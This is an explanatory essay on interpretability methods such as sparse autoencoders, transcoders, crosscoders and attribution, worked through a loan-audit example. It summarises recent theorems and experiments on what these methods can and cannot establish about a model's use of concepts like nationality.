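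Much of the disagreement may also concern different parts of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects compression of this kind in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and updates, but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and that the residual stream needs compression more. Many SAEs are applied to the residual stream, whose individual numbers have no special status. As Elhage and colleagues explain for word embeddings, someone could mix the numbers with an invertible transformation, undo it in the next weights and get an identical model. An auditor who studies the residual stream therefore has to find meaningful directions even if every neuron has one clear function.

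### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder measures how strongly each feature is present in the activation h, and the decoder adds the features up to rebuild it:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z has one entry per dictionary feature, and nearly all entries are zero for any one token. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction, dᵢ, usually with length one. The rebuilt activation, ĥ, is therefore a constant plus the sum of zᵢdᵢ over the active features. The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, is the part of the activation the SAE fails to rebuild.

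In the basic design σ is a ReLU, and training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises feature activity. A larger λ gives fewer active features and larger errors. Neither term depends on what a person would find meaningful or on the model's output. Researchers hope that a dictionary that rebuilds activations from few features will contain the concepts the model uses, but training doesn't test whether it does.

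The second term also has an unwanted effect, because the SAE can lower it by understating every feature. If a feature's true strength is 2.2 and λ is 0.4, the loss is lowest at a strength of 2.0. Researchers have therefore developed other ways to enforce sparsity. Suppose that, before σ, the encoder gives four features the values 2.2, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5:

- ReLU keeps every positive value, here three of them, and relies on the penalty in the loss to make positive values rare.
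- TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1 only 2.2 survives. No penalty is necessary, so the strengths don't shrink, but a comma gets as many features as the most informative word in the application.
- BatchTopK applies the limit to a batch of tokens together. With an average of one feature per token and two tokens in the batch, it keeps the two largest values overall. If the other token's values are all below 0.9, the first token gets two features and the other gets none. After training, a fixed threshold usually replaces this rule, so that a token's features don't depend on which other texts happen to be in the batch.
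- JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold and passes any value above it unchanged. With thresholds of 0.5, the values 2.2 and 0.9 survive. Training penalises the number of active features and needs an approximate gradient, because that number changes in jumps.

With all four, "inactive" means a value fell below a cut-off. A weak trace of nationality could fall below the cut-off on every application and so never appear in the auditor's list.

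### An audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the bank's model relies on any concept that nobody suspected.

1. She runs a large body of text through the model and saves the activations at one layer. General text gives broad coverage, while loan applications give the SAE more chance to learn distinctions that matter in lending.
2. She trains an SAE on these activations or downloads one. Google has published SAEs for its Gemma models, for instance. A downloaded SAE belongs to one model and one layer, so it may fit badly if the bank has since fine-tuned the model.
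3. She checks the reconstruction by measuring the error, and by running the model with ĥ in place of h to see how much the loan scores change.
4. She ranks the features, since she can't examine tens of thousands of them.
5. She has a language model label the top features. For each one, it reads the passages with the strongest activation and writes a short description. She may also be able to consult a reference atlas of features that others have described.
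6. She scores each label on held-out text, which the labelling model hasn't seen.
7. She ablates or steers the features that still look important, and measures the change in the score.

The ranking in step 4 determines what she sees. She could rank features by how much more active they are in refused applications than in approved ones, which shows association. Or she could estimate each feature's contribution to the score F:

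contributionᵢ = zᵢ × (∇F(h) · dᵢ)

This applies gradient times input to features instead of tokens, so it can also miss a feature where the output is flat. Tiwari and colleagues' two rankings overlapped only slightly, which shows that the choice has large effects.

To ablate a feature in step 7, she subtracts its contribution from h, which becomes h − zᵢdᵢ, and leaves everything else unchanged, including the reconstruction error. To steer, she adds a chosen multiple of the feature's direction, so h becomes h + αdᵢ. If she instead replaced h with an edited version of ĥ, she would also remove the reconstruction error, and couldn't tell which of the two changes had changed the score.

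### Where labels go wrong

Labels based on the strongest examples can be too narrow. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic but also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An SAE feature can also respond weakly to a wider range of inputs than its strongest examples show. If most loan applications activate it weakly, a label based on its strongest examples describes the wrong cases.

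Such a label also describes only what activates a unit, which may differ from the unit's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about password-cracking software and one about who wrote one of the Gospels. A machine-written description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Some neurons that look incoherent from their inputs may therefore look more coherent from their outputs, so an auditor should examine both.

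Tigges and colleagues scored descriptions of neurons with tests that work equally well for SAE features. In a detection test, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. In a simulation test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Putting these predicted values into the network reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. In a third test, a model used the description to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

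In a loan audit, random text makes for an easy test of a feature's label. The label "personal finance" would separate loan applications from recipes and football reports, whether the feature tracks debt, nationality or the layout of the form. The auditor should also test the label on near misses, such as applications with missed payments from people of other nationalities. Even then, a high label score doesn't prove that the model learned the concept, because features from SAEs trained on randomly initialised networks can also score well.

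### Feature splitting and absorption

The number of features that describe a concept depends partly on the size of the dictionary. A small SAE might have one feature for missed payments, while a larger one might have separate features for missed mortgage payments, card payments and rent. Researchers call this feature splitting. All of these features can be accurate, but an auditor who ablates only the mortgage feature will underestimate how much missed payments matter. She also can't compare two SAEs by counting how many of their features relate to debt.

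Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature still exists but, for no apparent reason, stays inactive on some inputs where it should activate. Suppose the dictionary has a feature for missed payments and another for student loans. An application about missed student-loan payments should activate both. If their directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, they contribute 2 to the penalty term. A single feature that points halfway between them rebuilds the same activation with a strength of √2, about 1.41. Training therefore favors building missed payments into the student-loan feature and leaving the general one inactive on these applications.

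The general feature still has a sensible label and performs well on most held-out examples. But an auditor who checks the "missed payments" feature will find it inactive for an applicant who missed several student-loan payments, and may wrongly conclude that the model failed to detect them. To establish that the model did not detect a concept, she needs to test the feature on many varieties of that concept and check whether other features activate for some of them instead.

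### One loan application through every method

A two-number example shows how these problems can produce a false accusation. Let the activation for one application be h = (2, 1), where the first coordinate represents missed payments and the second represents nationality. The model's refusal score is 3 times the first coordinate, so it is 6, and nationality has no effect on it.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
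|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 2 × 3 and 1 × 0 | 6 for missed payments, 0 for nationality |
| Integrated gradients or SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | The same, because the score is a weighted sum | 6 for missed payments, 0 for nationality |
| LIME | Fits a linear model to altered copies of h | Coefficients of 3 and 0 if the fit is exact |
| Probe for nationality | Reads the second coordinate | Perfect accuracy |
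| Concept vector for nationality, (0, 1) | (3 × 0) + (0 × 1) | Derivative of 0 |
| SAE with one active feature, (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8 × 2) + (0.6 × 1) = 2.2 | 5.28 for the mixed feature, 0.72 for the error |

The attribution methods and the concept vector give the right answer about use. The probe correctly reports that nationality is present.

The SAE's feature has a value of 2.2, so the SAE rebuilds the model's activation as 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.76, 1.32). This captures 4.84 of the activation's squared length of 5, or 96.8%. Multiplying the first rebuilt coordinate by 3 gives the feature's contribution to the score, 5.28. The reconstruction error, (0.24, −0.32), contributes the remaining 0.72 of the score. The error therefore accounts for 3.2% of the squared length but 12% of the score, so the reconstruction figure alone would understate its effect on the score.

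An SAE could easily learn this mixed feature if missed payments and nationality often occur together in its training text. Two separate features would rebuild h exactly, with strengths of 2 and 1 and a penalty of 3λ. The mixed feature has a penalty of 2.2λ and a squared error of 0.16. If we ignore shrinkage, the mixed feature gives a lower total loss whenever λ is above 0.2.

Suppose that in the text used to label the feature, the missed-payments coordinate goes up to only 2 and the nationality coordinate goes up to 5. A passage at (2, 0) activates the feature at 1.6, while a passage at (0, 5) activates it at 3.0. The strongest examples will mostly be about nationality, so the labelling model might reasonably label the feature "applicant's nationality". An auditor relying on that label would report that nationality contributed 5.28 of the 6 points towards refusal, when it contributed nothing.

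The usual checks might not catch the mistake. The label would do well on held-out text, because passages about nationality do activate the feature. Ablating the feature would cut the score from 6 to 0.72, and steering with one extra unit would raise it by 2.4. Both results would show that the feature's direction affects the score, but they wouldn't show that the part of the direction named in the label has any effect.

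Changing only the applicant's nationality, which lowers the second coordinate from 1 to 0, reveals the mistake because the score stays at 6. The feature's activation falls from 2.2 to 1.6 and its contribution from 5.28 to 3.84, while the reconstruction error's contribution rises from 0.72 to 2.16. Nationality changes how the SAE divides up the score without changing the score. In a real model nobody knows the axes in advance, but an auditor can still compare the outputs for applications that differ only in nationality before she puts "nationality" in a report.

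### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the model. A transcoder imitates a computation, usually that of an MLP. It reads the MLP's input x and uses a few active features to predict the MLP's output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − W_dec z‖² + sparsity penalty, with z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

For simplicity, the loss leaves out the decoder's constant. In the lending example, a transcoder could imitate the final step that turns h into a score. A feature that reads only the first coordinate and multiplies it by 3 would reproduce the score exactly, so including nationality wouldn't make the transcoder more accurate. An SAE has to rebuild nationality because it is part of the activation, whether or not later steps use it. However, if missed payments and nationality always rose and fell together in the training text, the transcoder couldn't separate them either.

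Researchers use transcoders to build attribution graphs, which trace one output back through the model. They replace the MLPs with transcoder features for a given prompt, and hold fixed the attention weights and the scaling factors that the model computed for that prompt. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and reconstruction errors, plus constants. The strength of a link from feature s to feature t is

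linkₛₜ = zₛ × (dₛ carried through the fixed connections · eₜ)

where dₛ is the direction that s writes and eₜ is the direction that t reads. Software removes weak links, and a person often groups similar features. For a refused applicant, the graph might lead from the tokens "missed two payments" to a feature for late repayment, then to one for credit risk, and finally to "deny".

Unlike a list of features, the graph shows a route. But it applies to only one prompt, and it doesn't explain why the attention weights had the values they did. Error nodes mark where the transcoders failed to match the model, so the more of the score flows through them, the less of the decision the graph explains. It also matters whether the same routes reappear when someone repeats the analysis. The nodes can be neurons instead of learned features; inneratom-ai credits the research organisation Transluce with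 showing that circuits made of neurons can also be sparse and faithful.

### Crosscoders for comparing two models

If the bank updates its model, an auditor could train one SAE on each version, but the two dictionaries might differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the update. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both. It reads the activations of models A and B on the same text, computes a single list of feature strengths, and rebuilds each model's activation with a separate decoder:

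z = σ(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + b)

ĥ_A = D_A z and ĥ_B = D_B z

Each feature therefore has one strength but two directions, one per model. If the two directions have similar lengths, the models share the feature. If the direction for A has almost no length, the feature may be new in B. The auditor then labels and tests these candidates like any other features.

Some features that look new will also exist in the old model. A common version of the crosscoder's training loss penalises each feature's strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions, one in each model. The crosscoder can then reduce its loss by shrinking a direction to zero in the model where the feature is weak, which makes a shared feature look new. Before reporting that the update introduced a concept, the auditor should look for it in the old model by other means, such as a probe.

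A simpler way to study a fine-tuned model is to compare each neuron with the same neuron in the base model, which requires no learned dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* and report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The method needs a one-to-one match between neurons, so it doesn't suit models with different architectures, which a crosscoder can compare.

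A crosscoder can also miss a change that happens after the layer it reads. Suppose the update leaves the lending activation at (2, 1) but changes the refusal score from 3 times the first coordinate to 3 times the first coordinate, plus the second coordinate. The score rises from 6 to 7 because nationality now counts against the applicant. The crosscoder can't detect this change because the activations at this layer are identical in both versions.

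## Theory: what each kind of explanation can and cannot establish

An auditor who ranks SAE features by how much more active they are in refused applications has observed an association. If she then ablates the top features to reduce refusals, she assumes that the association predicts the effect of an intervention. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that this assumption does not hold in general.

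### Why association does not determine the effect of an intervention

Suppose that missed payments and nationality always rise together in the auditor's sample, so that every activation has the form (t, t), and that the refusal score is always 3t. Many different models fit these data:

score = 3 × first + c × (first − second)

The bracket is zero for every application in the sample, so c can be any number without changing any score, correlation or probe. But if the auditor adds one unit to the first coordinate alone, the score changes by 3 + c. It rises by 3 if c is 0, stays the same if c is −3 and falls by 2 if c is −5. Her data therefore determine neither the size nor the sign of the effect.

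The general theorem covers any statistic that depends only on observed activations and outputs, including correlations, rank tests, differences between class averages and probe coefficients. It assumes that the intervention moves activations, on average, in a direction along which the observed activations don't vary, and that the auditor can't rule out models that differ by an added linear term like the one above. More varied prompts would cover more directions, but in the team's tests, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members. Their differences span at most ten directions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions.

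An auditor might still fit a straight line to the scores and use its slope to predict what an edit will do. Guo and colleagues compare this prediction with the edit's first-order effect, which is the edit times the model's gradient, averaged over prompts. The gap has three terms:

predicted change − first-order effect = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

- The Stein residual arises when the model's response is curved. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as income rises to £50,000 and then stays flat, and half the applicants earn £25,000 and half £100,000. The line through their scores predicts that £15,000 more income would add 0.1. The gradients give 0.3 for the first group and 0 for the second, an average of 0.15.
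- The omitted-variable term arises when the probe's reading rises and falls with something that the edit leaves alone. If c is 0 in the example above, the score depends only on missed payments. A probe that reads nationality still finds a slope of 3, although editing nationality alone does nothing.
- The edit-gradient covariance arises when an edit is larger on the prompts where the model is more sensitive. Suppose a feature has strength 2 on half the applications, where each unit adds 1 to the score, and strength 0 on the rest, where it would add nothing. Multiplying the average strength by the average sensitivity gives 0.5, but ablating the feature lowers the score by 1 on average. Steering adds the same amount everywhere, so this term is zero.

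Guo and colleagues tested how well gradients and probes predict the effect of ablating a single SAE feature. They used GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a public SAE, on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers, and measured the change in the log-probability of the answer. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17 to 35%.

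A coin toss would get 50%, but the scoring counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change whenever a feature was active only on earlier tokens. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a real first-order effect, but the probe predicted an effect at or near zero. Probes that averaged over all tokens fixed most of this problem but still overstated the effects overall.

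The probe's slopes were also far too large, typically 130 to 400 times the effect of a small steering step among features the team chose for their large slopes. One example, which the team picked after seeing the results, shows how this can mislead a search. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that an association-based method ranked first barely changed that probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

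Despite the theorem, an auditor with white-box access can estimate what an edit will do by computing the gradient, which takes one backward pass per prompt. The theorem limits anyone who has only recorded activations and outputs, or who has the model but ranks features by association anyway. But when the team steered with five times a feature's largest observed activation, the real effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most features.

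### Whether an SAE's dictionary is unique

Even an accurate estimate of a feature's effect is hard to interpret if retraining the SAE would have produced different features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if two independent training runs, with unlimited data from the same source, would give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same feature strengths for each activation. The features may differ in order or sign.

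The second requirement doesn't follow from the first. Suppose both runs learn four features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and each may use two at a time. They can rebuild the activation (1.4, 1.4) perfectly in two ways:

1.4 × (1, 0) + 1.4 × (0, 1) = (1.4, 1.4)

1 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 1.4)

One auditor would report separate features for missed payments and nationality, while the other would report two features that each mix them. Nelson and colleagues use a dictionary of this kind to prove that a second encoder can match the first one's reconstruction and still activate different features. They prove only that such dictionaries exist, so a given trained SAE may not have one.

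They also prove that two SAEs will nearly agree under four conditions:

- Both SAEs rebuild the activations with little error.
- Features that occur together, or in any two inputs taken together, point in sufficiently different directions.
- Features appear in varied combinations, so that no two always occur together.
- Within each combination, the strengths of the features vary freely enough.

The second condition is a weaker form of the restricted isometry property from signal processing. For any list of strengths z on the features active in two inputs, it requires

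(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖W_dec z‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where a smaller δ means that the features overlap less. The four-feature dictionary fails this test. The two lists of strengths differ by 1.4, 1.4, −1 and −1, which has a squared length of 5.92, but decoding that difference gives zero. Checking every possible combination in a large dictionary would be infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues require the property only for combinations that occur in the data. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to new kinds of text.

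The fourth condition is stronger than in the first version of the proof because the team found the original too weak when they formalised the argument in Lean, a proof-checking language.

SAE features have been less reproducible on real activations than on the theory's idealised data. The team built an SAE with a penalty for overlapping features and a more powerful encoder. On the simpler of two synthetic datasets, 99.7% of the features active in either of two runs were active in both. On Pythia-160M, a small research model, the figure was 37.5%, slightly below the 39.8% for a standard SAE, even though the new design reconstructed activations more accurately. A simpler change, allowing negative strengths, raised the figure to 63.1%. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't by itself make an SAE's explanation of an application reproducible.

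Identifiability also does not guarantee correctness. Two SAEs could both learn the mixed feature from the earlier lending example and lead an auditor to make the same false accusation.

### Why a larger dictionary does not settle the matter

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) examines whether a large enough SAE would converge on a model's true concepts. It tests whether SAEs find features that are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into simpler features). The tests used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

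To test completeness, researchers inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE had missed, and if it got worse, the feature mostly duplicated what was already there. Features whose directions had no close match in the smaller SAE tended to improve reconstruction. An SAE with 1,536 features had 657 of these when compared with an SAE half its size, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". An auditor using only the smaller SAE couldn't have found that feature.

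A problem with larger dictionaries is that some of their features combine simpler ones. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can learn six features and activate two of them, "blue" and "square", for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn all nine combinations and activate only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary because fewer features activate, even though the combined features add no information.

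To look for features that combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so these breakdowns are far from complete.

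The study covers two small models and doesn't include the largest SAEs. It doesn't determine whether a single correct set of concepts exists. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

### Computing features in one pass

An SAE's encoder calculates all feature strengths in a single pass. Classical sparse coding instead solves a separate problem for each activation h:

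minimise ½‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where W is the dictionary. An algorithm starts from zero and improves the strengths z step by step. The one-pass encoder is faster, but it learns which features tend to occur together in its training text and may do badly when they occur in new combinations.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains why the difference between linear and nonlinear methods could matter under superposition. Suppose a model has a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear method needs an activation of about 920 numbers to recover the active concepts, while a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 numbers, which is enough for the nonlinear method but far too few for the linear one. A linear probe could therefore fail to read a concept that the model does represent.

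The team tested this on synthetic data with known concepts. During training, concept 1 might appear with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but 1 and 3 appeared together only in the test. When the step-by-step method had the true dictionary, the concept strengths it estimated predicted a label with about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. SAEs did much worse, and more training data didn't close the gap.

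The main cause was the dictionary rather than the encoder. When the team kept an SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the step-by-step method, the results hardly improved, because many of the learned directions were wrong. An auditor therefore can't make up for a poor dictionary by using a better encoder. Classical dictionary learning found better directions in small problems but also failed with 10,000 concepts. Nelson and colleagues found something similar on real activations, where a step-by-step solver gave less consistent features across training runs than the SAE's own encoder.

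On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B, step-by-step coding with its own dictionary averaged 95.8% accuracy, an SAE 94.6%, and a probe on the raw activations 95.6%. These small differences were measured on familiar kinds of text. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language, so nobody has shown that the large failures on synthetic data also occur in natural language.

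### Attribution graphs and the features just below the cutoff

Mistakes in a list of features also affect graphs that connect one layer's features to the next. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies these graphs between TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. The graphs use gradients to predict how changing one feature will affect features in the next layer, on the assumption that the same features will stay active.

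That assumption can fail after a small change. Suppose the next layer's SAE keeps only the highest-scoring feature, and the top two candidates score 2.0 and 1.9. Ablating an earlier feature lowers the first score to 1.8. The first feature then falls to zero and the second jumps from zero to 1.9, whereas the graph predicts that the first will fall from 2.0 to 1.8.

Li ablated one feature at a time in five public pairs of SAEs for small Pythia models. Between 74 and 89% of the ablations changed which features were active at the next layer. In those cases, features that became active or inactive accounted for most of the change at that layer. Features just below the cutoff also explain much of the disagreement between graphs from different training runs.

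As a remedy, Li proposes a "margin graph", which predicts every feature's new score and then selects the top features again. On one pair of SAEs, it reduced the median error in the predicted feature strengths from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. In a grammar task, however, the better feature predictions gave worse predictions of the model's output. When Li put the predicted features back into the model, the average error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

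The explanation is the SAE's reconstruction error, which Li's test held fixed. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction changes more than the model's real activation does, and a change in the error cancels the excess. Much of the apparent switching between features may therefore come from the SAE's selection rule and have little to do with the model's computation.

The problem was much smaller in a pair of ReLU SAEs, which have no fixed limit on active features, and the ordinary graph's error there was only 0.075. The results come from small models, and the output test covers one task and one pair. Even an accurate list of which features switch on and off could still give a refused applicant a poor account of what moved the score. An auditor interested in a few interventions can rerun the model with each change, which was also faster than the margin graph for the numbers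 of interventions Li timed on a data-centre chip.

### What attribution scores cannot tell an applicant

Input attribution does not need a learned dictionary, but it has its own impossibility results. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether an input's score can be used to infer what would happen if that input changed. For example, a refused applicant deciding whether to pay off a debt needs to know how doing so would affect the model's decision.

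Their main theorem covers methods that are linear as well as complete, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear means that if the model simply adds up separate functions of each item, each item gets the score it would get on its own. The theorem has two further assumptions:

- The item can vary around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the applicant cares about.
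- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way near the application and follow different straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, no test based on the attribution scores alone can be sure to beat random guessing. An example with income as the only input shows why. In model A, the approval score rises steadily from 0 at zero income to 1 at £100,000 and keeps rising. In model B, it rises from 0 at zero income to 1.5 at £50,000, then falls by 0.01 for every further £1,000. An applicant with £100,000 scores 1 in both models, so with a baseline of zero income both methods give income an attribution of 1. Another £1,000 would raise her score in model A and lower it in model B.

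This guarantee concerns the worst case, and a real bank is unlikely to use model B. But Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and changed one item at a time within a limited range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing at predicting whether to raise or lower an item and at finding items that affected the output. Plain gradients and LIME did better on some simple tables of data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

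The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients for sufficiently small changes, because they don't depend on a distant baseline. For a large change, such as paying off a whole loan, it is more reliable to change the item and query the model again, as many times as needed to answer the question.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Complete here means that the ranking orders every pair of inputs. The proof assumes only the "Rashomon property", which means that equally good models can differ in which input matters more. If one version of the bank's model relies more on income and an equally accurate version relies more on savings, a faithful ranking must change between them. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one version or leave the two inputs tied.

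### Which audit questions these results limit

The theorems hold whenever their assumptions are met, but the experiments on dictionary size, one-pass encoding and attribution graphs might give different results on larger models. None of these findings undermines the black-box test of changing one item and comparing the scores.

| Result | Audit question | What the auditor can't conclude | What she can do instead |
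|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' theorem | Use | That ablating the features most associated with refusal will reduce refusals | Compute gradients, then run the ablation |
| Nelson and colleagues' theorems | Discovery and comparison | That different features in two SAEs reflect a difference between two models | Train several SAEs on each model and look for differences that recur |
| Leask and colleagues' experiments | Discovery and absence | That the dictionary contains every concept, or that each feature is a single concept | Try several dictionary sizes |
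| Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments | Presence and absence | That a concept is missing because no probe or feature detected it | Test new combinations of known concepts |
| Li's experiments | Single decision | That a route in the graph will stay the same when one feature changes | Rerun the model with the change |
| Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem | Single decision and use | That an item with a positive score would raise the output if it increased, or that one with a zero score has no effect | Change the item and query the model |
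| *The Attribution Impossibility* | Comparison | That a new ranking after retraining means the model has become better or worse | Report which rankings change between equally accurate models |

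## Control experiments: random baselines, repeated training and benchmark noise

Suppose an auditor finds a feature labelled "applicant's nationality", and a judge model using that label predicts when the feature is active with 90% accuracy. To interpret that score, the auditor needs to know what the same procedure would score if there were nothing to find. Control experiments measure this by randomising whatever the explanation is supposed to describe and repeating the procedure. If the score hardly drops, the original score wasn't evidence of what was randomised.

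The older explanation methods had controls of this kind before SAEs did:

- Attribution: Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones. A heatmap that stays the same can't reflect what the network learned.
- Probes: Hewitt and Liang gave words arbitrary labels and trained probes to predict them. A probe that succeeds has memorised the labels, so its accuracy on a real property may also owe more to the probe than to the model.
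- TCAV: researchers build concept vectors from random sets of examples and check that the real concept scores clearly higher.

An SAE explanation involves two trained networks, the model and the SAE, so a control can randomise either one.

### A test with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first used artificial activations whose true features they knew. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. The researchers trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 features each: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which must also rebuild activations from smaller parts of its dictionary. To measure recovery, they found the SAE feature with the highest cosine similarity to each true feature. Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that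 coincide and 0 for two at right angles.

In the more realistic version of the test, some true features were active thousands of times more often than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A lender's SAE would therefore be most likely to miss rare concepts, such as one that appears in one application in 10,000, and the lender could not detect the omission from the explained variance.

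When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it still explained about two-thirds of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every activation allows fewer alternative solutions.

The test is hard because 100 numbers is close to the minimum. The calculation from sparse coding theory that gave 920 numbers for a million concepts gives about 101 here. The artificial features also switched on independently of each other, unlike real concepts. On a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the ground truth, but its advantage did not carry over to a real language model.

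### Partly random SAEs on a real model

For real activations nobody has a list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three versions that they had partly randomised:

- Frozen decoder: the feature directions stay at their random starting values. Only the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, so chance largely determines which texts activate a feature. The directions and the activation thresholds learn.
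- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The encoder learns freely.

They trained all of these on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features, and scored them on reconstruction and three other standard tests. For interpretability, they had a language model label 200 features and ran a detection test on each label with 100 passages. For sparse probing, they picked the one feature that best separated two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how well it classified new text. For causal editing, they replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for the city's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language as French.

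The headline comparison is close. The random baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the last two baseline scores come from different baselines, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs at one layer show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
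|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close on one-feature probing but does badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Because each SAE was trained only three times, these tests could easily miss small differences.

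The scores of the fully frozen versions are still uncomfortably high. One reason is that the probing test picks the best of 73,728 features, and some of those will match almost any concept by chance. Some tests also produce only a narrow range of scores. At the later Gemma layer, every editing score for BatchTopK fell between 0.491 and 0.512, whether or not the autoencoder was trained, so an auditor would learn almost nothing from a good editing score there.

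### How random the loosest baseline is

The soft-frozen decoder produces the most striking results, including an interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. How strongly these results count against SAEs depends on how much training can improve a decoder direction while keeping its cosine similarity to its initial value at 0.8.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that an SAE can learn very little when each feature must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions. In a space that large, the chance that any of the 73,728 starting directions is that close to a given concept's direction is below one in 10³¹⁵, so the SAE can't place a feature exactly on the concept.

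It can get a good part of the way, though. A direction at the limit has the form

0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (any direction at right angles to the start)

A feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concept even if its starting direction is at right angles to that concept. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and the best of 73,728 random directions reaches only about 0.1. The soft-frozen decoder is therefore partly trained. Tighter limits leave less room for learning, but at a limit of 0.95 the learned part can still reach 0.31. The SAE with that limit scored 0.637 on one-feature probing and 0.681 on editing.

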